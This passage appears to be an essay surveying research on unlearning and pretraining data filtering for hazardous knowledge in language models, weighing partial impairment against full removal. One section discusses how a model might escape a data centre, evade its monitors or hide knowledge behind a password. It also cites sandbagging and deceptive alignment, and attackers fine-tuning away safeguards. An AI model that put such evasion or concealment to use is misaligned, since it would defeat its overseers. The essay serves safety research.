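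The main objection is that an expert would notice the errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Such people could discard much of the bad advice and use the rest. They were also more likely to succeed without a model, so undetected errors protect best against the least dangerous users. O'Brien gives the example of his own programming, where he already knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from models that automate his experiments.

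Even a novice might be able to get expert-level checking of the impaired model's advice by asking another model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that language models may already find critical errors in laboratory protocols better than people with a relevant degree and hands-on experience. This matters mainly when the second model will check a protocol that it would refuse to write, because a novice who could get the dangerous advice from the second model would have no reason to use the impaired one. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, adds that people could catalogue the false facts in a model, or sample its answers many times and filter them against an outside source.

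Faulty advice could also encourage more attempts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that if AI makes a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more groups may try it, and one may succeed. If impairment halved each group's chance of success but twice as many groups tried, the expected number of successes would stay the same. An intact model would make the feat seem just as achievable, though, so this risk is a reason to prefer a model that refuses over one that gives bad advice, but it doesn't favor an intact model over an impaired one.

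### One layer among several

Partial impairment does not have to stop an attacker by itself. Lee (2025), in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describes safety as several layers of defence, including unlearning, that together push risk towards zero. He thinks suppression may be sufficient for some threats, depending on their severity. The other layers need help, since the models' existing safeguards did not meaningfully impede novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

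Impairment can also make the other layers of defense work better. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge has to work it out, look it up or get it from the user, all of which give a monitoring system more to detect. Lee makes this point about models that reason in readable text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested how data filtering combines with circuit breaking, which resembles RMU but trains the model to make its activations on dangerous text perpendicular to the original ones. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. Filtered models could use the abstract to answer, although they had not learned the material in training, while models with circuit breaking mostly could not. But circuit breaking wore off quickly under further training, even on unrelated text, whereas filtering held up. Each layer covered a weakness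 of the other, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the missing text.

Layered safeguards help only if an attack that defeats one does not defeat the rest. On a hosted model, a jailbreak that gets past a refusal still has to get past the impairment and the monitoring. On an open-weight model, the developer does not monitor use, and fine-tuning may undo the refusals and the impairment together. The layering argument is therefore much stronger for hosted models.

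For open-weight models, the case for partial impairment has to rest on the cost and delay it imposes on attackers. O'Brien and colleagues concede that once someone can fine-tune a model at all, a few thousand more steps cost very little. They expect the bottleneck to be good training data, which could require tens of thousands of dollars plus expert help. Developers may be able to increase the amount of data attackers need. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a test case and added gradient ascent steps to pretraining on filtered data. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model's predictions on biomedical papers as one trained with filtering alone. That is a real obstacle if data is scarce, but for an attacker who already has a large collection of papers, it mostly means a longer fine-tuning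 run.

Critics reply that a weak layer can create false confidence. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods fail when someone compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, a common way to save memory, and warns people who rely on unlearning for safety certification. O'Brien worried in autumn 2026 that companies were treating data filtering as a robust solution and that his own 2025 paper had painted "a too rosy picture". His co-author's confident statement in the University of Oxford announcement is an example of the tone he now regrets. One reader, who had seen little sign of this among open-source developers, asked O'Brien which companies he meant, so it isn't clear how common the mistake is.

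False confidence does harm when it changes a decision. A developer might drop another safeguard because the model is "unlearned", or publish weights that it would otherwise have kept private. The second mistake is worse, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer who would have released the model anyway loses nothing by impairing it first.

### Keeping legitimate use

Vaccine researchers and security staff need much of the knowledge that attackers want. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* describes "concept bleeding", in which unlearning a hazardous subject also damages a model's ability in harmless science, because the two share vocabulary and ways of reasoning. If stronger unlearning does more damage, partial impairment preserves more of that ability than full removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar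 trade-off, in which unlearning can make models "substantially safer" at the expense of some positive uses.

Partial impairment leaves an attacker the same abilities it leaves a vaccine researcher. Roger gives the example of a developer who wants a model to help students with hacking competitions but not to help criminals. Both groups need the same knowledge, so removing it would hinder both. Partial impairment also makes the model worse for both, so it favours honest users only if they cope with the errors better than criminals do.

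Partial impairment may well hinder a secret project more than a university laboratory, because the laboratory can ask colleagues, order outside tests and repeat a failed experiment openly, while the secret project lacks most of these options. This is probably the best version of the argument, although it needs a trial that compares the two kinds of user. It also conflicts with the argument from undetected errors, because the mistakes that best mislead a novice attacker would also mislead an honest student. Roger lists this among the drawbacks of teaching models false facts.

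Removal may also prevent less legitimate use than the argument assumes. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering. They suggest that the provider of a hosted model could give trusted users access to databases of the missing knowledge, which a filtered model can still use when it appears in the prompt. Li and colleagues would give approved users the unaltered model instead. Neither solution works for open weights, where everyone gets the same file. Some users never need the knowledge. Sarah Edwards, a British MP whose remarks appear in O'Brien's forum thread, asked in October 2026 why models for the public sector had to be trained on everything when they might do only very specific tasks.

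### No more than is already available

A developer might also consider a release acceptable if it gives attackers no more ability than they can already get, even if the model is not harmless. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took this position when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reported that the company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Partial impairment suits this goal because it only has to remove whatever ability the model adds beyond existing models.

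The hard part is deciding what is already available. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if an attacker could connect a model to a search tool, the model probably added little, because the attacker could search directly. O'Brien has since rejected this reasoning, saying it relied too much on the chatbots of that summer. Models now do long tasks, so comparing them with available information misses most of what they add.

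Which models count as available also matters. The most capable hosted models come with refusals and monitoring, so an open-weight model that equals them still gives attackers something new, the same ability without those safeguards. A developer could compare its model only with other open-weight models, but then the permitted level of capability rises as stronger ones are released. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models lagged closed ones by six to twelve months. A standard tied to what is already available therefore mainly delays attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. The delay is useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and fix flaws, and probably less useful in biology, where new defences usually take longer.

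### Whether missing knowledge would hinder a takeover

Roger argues that removing certain information from AI systems would make it harder for them to take over if they tried. A model with no knowledge of biology would have difficulty threatening people with biological weapons. Planning a takeover would be harder for a model that was never trained on text about takeover strategies or the countermeasures against them. Roger also imagines a model trying to hack its way out of a data centre when 90% of the software vulnerabilities it has learned about are fake. The model couldn't tell which ones were real, and trying a fake one would probably get it caught.

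Sondej and colleagues similarly note that models may learn about the safeguards used to control them and later use this knowledge to get around them. O'Brien points out that many proposed methods of controlling AI depend on computer security, so limiting a model's knowledge of hacking should help those methods work. He also worries that future models will train on detailed accounts of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

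Roger's argument is about removal, and how well it applies to partial impairment depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In his hacking example, a model choosing vulnerabilities at random would expose itself nine times out of ten on its first attempt. If only half the vulnerabilities were fake, the first attempt would work half the time. A human attacker with a private copy of the model can try again, but a closely monitored model may get only one attempt, so the same error rate protects better against the model. Even so, a 50% chance of failure is poor protection against a takeover, and that protection is lost if the model can test its ideas somewhere unobserved.

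Whether partial impairment is enough also depends on the kind of knowledge. Virology involves many details that are hard to rediscover, so losing a good part of them should seriously handicap a model. With knowledge of safeguards, one accurate description of the monitoring system may be enough for the model to work out what to avoid, even if it has lost many others.

The method of impairment also matters. Training that only makes certain words less likely in the output might leave the model able to use the knowledge when choosing what to do. Scrambling the activations should interfere with the model's use of the knowledge, but perhaps only while the text resembles the forget set.

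Partial loss looks most useful for knowledge that a model could work out again with enough time. Roger puts known types of software vulnerability and persuasion strategies in this group, and thinks that removing them would help if developers monitored the model's written reasoning. Lee similarly expects ignorance to limit the damage that a model with a secret goal could do, and expects monitors to catch the model more easily if it has to work out the missing knowledge. Partial loss is enough for this purpose if it forces the model to do more of its reasoning in writing, but this works only while models still reason in readable language. Roger would let models keep the relevant knowledge if they work on cybersecurity or on problems such as deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals. Some of these models might also have unusually broad access to a developer's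 systems.

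## The case that only removal counts

Partial impairment protects people only until someone restores the ability. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger argues that unlearning should remove the information from the weights, because making a model behave as if it lacked the information is a much weaker safeguard.

Suppressed knowledge can return through a new prompt. Developers can only check for this by trying prompts, and nobody can try them all. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, which withstood many automated jailbreak searches, but people recovered the knowledge with prompts they wrote by hand. Li and colleagues' linear probes had also missed that knowledge.

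Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. A misaligned model might bring the knowledge back without outside help if it detected the developer's changes and worked backwards from them. Roger also imagines a model that appears to have forgotten hazardous facts but recalls them when a prompt contains a password. If this model also resisted fine-tuning, nobody without the password could show that the facts were still there.

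None of this would work on a model that no longer had the information, unless someone retaught it. Roger judged the methods of 2024 to be "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

### What it means for a fact to be gone

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking whether the weights would be any different if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and a model trained on that world's texts. Ordinary training would leave a trace of the date in each model's weights. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which world a model came from. With Y for the true answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning process, the condition is:

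I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, weights that determine the year hold one bit of information about it, weights that only shift the odds to three to one hold about 0.19 bits, and weights that leave the odds unchanged hold zero. The definition counts a fact as fully removed only at zero, but mutual information is continuous, so a method could remove most of the information about a fact without removing all of it.

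The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. Any model with some general knowledge can rule out that the organisation is a million years old, even after unlearning one date.

### The held-out fact test

Measuring this quantity directly would require training models in imaginary worlds, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, then split the facts at random into a training group, T, and a held-out group, V. They retrain the model on T, as an attacker might, and test it on questions about V. The facts in T give no clue to those in V, so if accuracy on V rises well above chance, the answers must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

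Retraining on T should undo a general tendency to withhold answers. The effect would spread from T to V if all the facts shared one inhibitor, as *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* proposes. Roger also expects the test to be fairly robust against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation, because retraining on T pushes the model to give the answers it has.

Suppose a model has learned when 500 lighthouses were built, and a developer unlearns all 500 dates. The attacker gets 400 of them and retrains the model, which then answers four-choice questions about the other 100. Before unlearning, the model knew 80 of those 100 dates and guessed the rest, so it got about 85 right. After unlearning it gets 25 right, the same as guessing. The score alone is compatible with very different changes to the weights, but retraining separates them:

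| What unlearning did to the dates | Correct after unlearning | Correct after retraining on the other 400 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid all of them | 25 | 85 | 100% |
| Hid half and erased half | 25 | 55 | 65% |
| Erased all of them | 25 | 25 | 29% |

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. Because some guesses are correct, the rate does not reach zero even when every date is gone.

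Deeb and Roger ran the test in 2024, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The first asked for the years of major events in the twentieth century. The second came from MMLU, with subjects grouped so that T and V never overlapped. For the third, they cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP down to 785 by dropping near-duplicates and questions that test skills. The fourth consisted of randomly generated names and birth years, which they first taught the model through fine-tuning.

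They unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training the model on wrong answers, and they kept the loss in general performance to 5% or less. For the three sets the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. In the lighthouse example, a rate of 88% would mean unlearning had erased about 17% of the dates the model knew and hidden the other 83%.

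Retraining still brought back most of the event dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%. It also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had published, so that model's low WMDP scores were probably mostly due to suppression. These results are two years old and predate MUDMAN and CIR, which aim to resist this kind of retraining.

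A model might also hide facts one at a time, so retraining it on some of them might not recover the others. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained it to unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge in the first half remained. They also trained it to keep answering questions about other invented people, which forced it to hide birth years person by person. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

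A low recovery rate after retraining shows only that this particular attack failed, so it doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on T might not recover the rest. A high recovery rate, however, is strong evidence that the information stayed.

### The synthetic birthdays

The first version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported recovering the birth years too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

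A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so a recovery rate below 35% is about what complete removal would produce if the original model knew nearly all of them. Roger's essay accompanied the uncorrected version, and its statement that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any set no longer holds for the birth-year set.

So unlearning does seem able to remove some facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Another possible explanation is that the model stores random birth years in isolation, because they are unrelated to anything else it has learned, and that isolated facts are easier to erase. But the years of historical events look nearly as isolated, and those came back, so the first explanation seems more likely, though one set of questions isn't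 enough to confirm it.

Dangerous knowledge mostly enters a model in pretraining, so the exception rarely applies to it. The exception matters more for testing removal methods. TOFU's invented biographies also enter the model through fine-tuning, so a method that does well on them, as NPO did, may be much worse at removing what a model learned in pretraining.

### Whether the test is too strict

A commenter on Roger's essay asked whether a model could fail the test even after complete removal. Suppose someone used a "magical scalpel" to cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The surrounding knowledge would still fit around what was missing, so a small amount of training on Harry Potter text might be enough to restore it. The test would then wrongly indicate that the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed.

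Roger doubted that this makes the test too strict. If a little training can recover the knowledge from the gap, a criminal or a misaligned model might be able to recover it too. His example is a model in which someone has replaced every fact with its opposite. Anyone who noticed could reverse the answers. In the lighthouse case, a developer might edit the model to give every date exactly ten years late. It would get every question wrong, but training on a few correct dates could teach it to subtract ten years and so recover the others. This model would rightly fail the test.

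For independent facts, I think the definition of removal settles the matter in Roger's favour.

If a model retrained on the construction dates of 400 lighthouses then gives the right date for a 401st, its weights must have held that date in some form, because the other 400 dates can't be used to work it out. If someone can read the year 1823 from the gap that removal left, the model still stores that year.

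The objection has more force when the facts are connected. A model that knows general biology and relearns part of virology can work out some of the rest, so its accuracy on V could rise without any hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried to exclude facts that could be inferred this way, but the birth years were the only facts they could test on a model that had never learned them. A model trained on filtered data could provide the same comparison for biology. If it gained as much from T as the unlearned model did, the gain would come from inference, not recall.

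The test also doesn't work for skills, because it requires independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, which can't be divided into independent parts. Roger still thinks removal could work for most skills, since they depend on particular pieces of information. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing a recursive function requires knowing a pattern that the models of 2024 could not have reinvented. He offers no experiment to support this, and the argument gets weaker as models get better at reinventing missing information.

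Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not strictly require removal, because a model may be safe enough if the information is sufficiently hard to reach. They aim for removal anyway because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and researchers have tended to overestimate it. For hosted models, their disagreement with defenders of partial impairment is therefore largely about whether anyone can tell when suppression is strong enough.

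### Leaving the material out

If unlearning can't remove dangerous information from a model, developers can try to filter it out of the training data. Roger lists this approach among his hopes, with two reservations. A large model might guess the missing facts from the remaining data, and developers would have to get the filter right the first time, because experiments on small models don't fully predict what a large one will learn.

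In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filter training data in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. A document stays in the training data if it contains fewer than two of these terms, and more than 90% of documents pass this way with almost no computation. The rest go to a small classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, which estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted material. The filter drops those that score above a threshold. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

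The study compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter dropped every document that the term list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it dropped only 4.96%. The models each had 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens and differed only in their data, so any difference in the models' knowledge came from the filter.

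The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. In one version of the test, the model saw only the question, and the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did little harm to general abilities, though O'Brien and colleagues mention slight losses on MMLU with the strong filter.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the biology papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models' scores rose but ended noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The researchers call this tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness because they don't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good training data.

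Unlike the held-out fact test, this experiment uses papers that teach the subject. The rising scores therefore show how quickly a filtered model can learn, and are not evidence that it already had hidden knowledge. The filtered models' resistance to training on unrelated text is better evidence of removal, because such text could expose hidden knowledge of virology but could teach little or none of it.

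Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. On O'Brien and colleagues' questions about paper abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and almost matched the unfiltered model with it. Providing the abstract is like giving the model a search tool that always finds the right page, so the test is easier than real research. Each question also requires only one fact, so the test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a plan. Even so, removing facts from the weights clearly did not remove the ability to understand them.

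Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information from a few documents to answer a scientific question, but does not need such specific information to be rude or to comply with a harmful request.

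### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI companies published findings in August 2025, and both saw much smaller effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at Anthropic that filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests.

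Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. Assuming a model guesses at random when it can't answer a question, filtering reduced the share of questions it could answer from about 12% to about 8%. The unfiltered model could answer few of the questions to begin with, and filtering left most of that ability intact.

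The choice of filter mattered in ways that were hard to predict. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their synthetic test documents but was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier and tried adding Claude as a second check on what it flagged. That combination slightly raised the model's score on the dangerous questions compared with no filtering. They suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a filter can do well on labelled examples and still do little to lower the model's score.

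*Deep Ignorance* may have had an easier task than Anthropic. Its term list came from the same papers that experts had used to write the WMDP biology questions, and its strong filter discarded whole documents that contained two flagged terms. Anthropic's filter looked for harmful content across four kinds of weapon. WMDP's proxy questions stop short of harmful material, so such a filter could leave in much of what the test covers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

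OpenAI's evidence comes from gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the company reused filters it had built for GPT-4o, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They compared the larger model with o4-mini, a hosted model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two performed about equally, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not led to "easy wins".

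This is weak evidence against removal. The two models may have differed in many other ways, and the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology data. A fact that appears in thousands of documents will still appear in thousands after half of them are removed. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that if extra biology data makes so little difference, attackers may not gain much from quickly adding it back.

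The model kept a lot of biology knowledge. After OpenAI trained it further on biology tasks and web browsing to find out how dangerous it could become, it scored slightly below o3, the company's stronger hosted model, on most biology tests. It still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols.

### How much a filtered model still knows

A filter can miss material in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites the example of GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. The paper proposes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which also keeps the harmless text around them.

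Its experiments used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured the effect of filtering in terms of computation. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering had a smaller effect, with a ratio of about one thirtieth. The filtered model retained some ability to predict medical text, about as much as a far smaller model would have, and the ratio measures how much of the subject the filter kept out.

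The effect of filtering grew with model size, which partly answers Roger's worry about small experiments. But 1.8 billion parameters is still small, and a model that reasons much better might infer more of what the filter removed.

Even a filter that misses nothing can leave some ability behind. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on protein sequences instead of text, because unwanted data is much easier to list there. They left all viral proteins out of the training data and compared models of increasing size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models had seen no viral proteins, so they must have learned this from the proteins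 of other organisms.

Removal is also a matter of degree. Filtering reduces what the weights hold about a subject, but some information gets through in stray passages and some can be inferred from related knowledge. The remaining argument for removal is that an attacker has to supply the missing material after filtering, whereas after most unlearning a few of the forgotten facts, or even unrelated text, can bring back the rest.

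Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing time. However, the filtered models in that paper had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

Roger never claimed that removal would be enough for every model. Removal can't stop a model from rediscovering forbidden information or learning it from the prompt, and he expects both to become more common as models improve. He also doesn't think removal would reduce the risk of a takeover by a radically superintelligent system. He thinks it would help most when AI systems first become both very useful and very dangerous.

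## The case that neither is enough

A model that has completely lost its knowledge of a dangerous subject can still reason and read. It might work the subject out from the biology, chemistry or programming it kept, or learn it from documents that a user or a search tool supplies. On the most pessimistic view, capable models will do this well enough that removal only delays an attacker. There is good evidence that models can use supplied material, but much less that they can work out the missing subject unaided.

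### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning could not control what a model does even if it worked perfectly. They divide knowledge into axioms, which a model has to be given, and theorems, which it can derive. Their example has six axioms (ears, eyes, tail, big, striped, gallops) and three theorems:

cat = ears + eyes + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

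zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer forbids a model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has every feature of a tiger, because those features are also part of its concepts of cats and zebras. If a user describes an animal as a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. It depends on in-context learning, the ability to learn a new concept or task from a prompt without any change to the model's weights. The developer could prevent it by removing one of the tiger's features, but this would also break the model's concept of a cat or a zebra.

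The ideal in the case for removal is a model that was never trained on the material. That model would fail here too, because a user can explain tigers to it just as easily. Unlearning can at best match that model, so better methods would not solve the problem.

The example is easier than most real attacks, because the user supplies the whole definition. Someone who can type out a complete laboratory protocol doesn't need the model to know it. The argument is stronger when an attacker can describe the result they want but not how to get it. Shumailov and colleagues think a model that knows enough general chemistry could work out how to make explosives for such an attacker, though they report no experiment. A reader of O'Brien's 2025 announcement of *Deep Ignorance* raised the same possibility, and asked whether he had tried questions that describe what a weapon does without naming it. The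 reader thought a developer could rule this out only by damaging the model's general scientific knowledge or reasoning, but conceded that language models had so far been bad at this kind of innovation.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading unlearning methods often leave a model unable to use the removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer. The paper treats this as a fault and offers variants that avoid it. The effect would be useful for a dangerous subject, but it probably comes from suppression, which further training can often undo. Filtering the training data keeps the facts out of the weights, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the model can still use them when the prompt supplies them.

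### Why a capability is harder to delete than data

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider requests to delete personal data the most viable use of unlearning, and argue that controlling a capability is much harder. The training examples that contain a person's address are fairly easy to identify. The examples behind general knowledge spread over many texts are harder to identify, and those behind an ability that combines knowledge with reasoning are harder still. A capability can arise from several pieces of knowledge in different fields, each harmless alone, so there may be no dangerous text to put in the forget set.

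Barez and colleagues give the examples of a model that rebuilds software exploits from basic programming concepts and a model that loses one chemical synthesis but arrives at another that is harder to detect. Developers would also struggle to specify in advance what to remove. They compare this problem to designing a reward for reinforcement learning, where developers often discover a loophole only after a system has exploited it. Unlearning would need similar rounds of revision as the harmful ability turned up in new forms, and developers could make these revisions only to hosted models.

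These are arguments about what could happen, and Barez and colleagues do not measure how often models rebuild removed capabilities. They also point out that researchers usually test a model right after unlearning, which reveals little about what it could reconstruct over a long period of work.

### Why agents changed O'Brien's mind

Long periods of work also led O'Brien to reassess filtering. In 2025 he had discounted search tools because an attacker could use them directly, and fine-tuning because an attacker who had the training papers could read them.

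This reasoning suits a chatbot that mainly answers questions. An agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools, can also read the papers, write and run programs, check the results and try again. Filtering a subject out of a model does not remove its capacity for this kind of work. An attacker with a search tool has the documents, but perhaps not the time or skill to do the work alone. O'Brien's evidence is that agents save him labour in his own programming, even though he already has the skill.

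He now considers filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. The 2025 paper already reported the attacks that worry him, and he thinks he should have made them its main message. He thinks robust protection would have to stop an open-weight model from learning the dangerous material or reasoning about it in context, which requires new science rather than more of the known techniques. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

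His experience is good evidence about software, where an agent can do nearly the whole job, but weaker evidence about biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work and the agent depends on what that person reports.

### Forgotten facts in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought, or trace, before they answer. If capable models rebuild the knowledge they have lost, it should reappear in their traces, longer thinking should restore accuracy, and larger models should recover more. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in the traces but have done little to vary thinking time or model size.

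In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. They used o3-mini to check each reasoning trace for leaks, counting any trace that introduced relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. They also tried R²MU, which extends RMU by scrambling activations on the model's own traces and holding its activations on worked mathematics problems steady.

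| Model | Treatment | Correct answers | Traces with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| | RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% |
| | R²MU | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| | RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| | R²MU | 30.7% | 0.0% |

After RMU, both models answered only slightly better than chance, so thinking had not restored their accuracy. But a person could still have learned something from reading their thinking traces. The larger model leaked more, and it also kept more of its original leak rate (36%, compared with 27% for the smaller model). The two models come from different families, so size may not be the cause.

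R²MU almost eliminated the leaks and preserved most of the models' mathematical ability. But *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) later found that on questions about fictional authors, R²MU models produced broken reasoning, such as endless repetition, for 95% to 100% of the prompts on forgotten material. If the same happened on WMDP, the traces contained few leaks because the models' reasoning had broken down. A developer might accept broken reasoning on questions about weapons, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone.

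Maccoby and Wang propose a method that doesn't change the weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace. At the first leak, the method cuts off the trace and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards an "I don't know" answer. This stopped nearly all leaks without the breakdown. The method is in effect a content filter, which Shumailov and colleagues had concluded developers would need anyway, but anyone running an open-weight model could leave the filter out.

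The best evidence on thinking time goes against the prediction. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, taught an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model about TOFU's invented authors, with a chain of thought for each question, and then made it forget some of them. In one version, they trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about 1% of the authors and left the chains of thought out of the training. Forgetting scored 0.92 out of 1 in the answers but only 0.08 in the chains of thought. When they also tested settings that shortened or skipped thinking, some models that seemed to have forgotten the answers under normal thinking revealed more. Perhaps unlearning had disrupted the reasoning but left a more direct route to the answer. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues made models think for longer than usual.

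Nobody can deduce the biography of an invented author, so the details that reappeared must still have been in the weights. The WMDP leaks probably also came from knowledge left in the weights, since RMU leaves most layers unchanged. These experiments give a reason to want removal, because they show that reasoning can expose suppressed knowledge, but they don't show that a model can rebuild knowledge it has lost.

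Multi-step questions raise the same difficulty. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) cites benchmarks in which models often reached a removed fact through a different chain of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark with six types of multi-step question about general knowledge. A model that passes such a test may have deduced the fact or recalled it when asked in a different way.

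### Reinventing an algorithm

Yang proposes a stricter test. A researcher would make a model unlearn a result together with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of reasoning that imply it. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. Yang ran no experiments but suggests starting with mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the answer.

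Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a looser version of this test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using three open-weight models and 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest routes. After unlearning, the models revealed nothing about the target algorithm in 90% to 96% of test questions on average. The models then had to solve programming tasks that required a method as fast as the target algorithm, with a Python interpreter and feedback on failed attempts. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

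| Model | Success with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints | Algorithms recovered at least once with no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 of 20 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Eleven of the 12 algorithms with difficulty ratings of 2 or 3 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the six rated 4 to 7 were.

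The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one trained to reason at length recovered far more. This is the closest the results come to showing that reasoning rebuilds lost knowledge, although that model was probably also better at programming to begin with. Extra rounds of feedback kept models from giving up and raised their success rates, but did not help them recover any additional algorithms.

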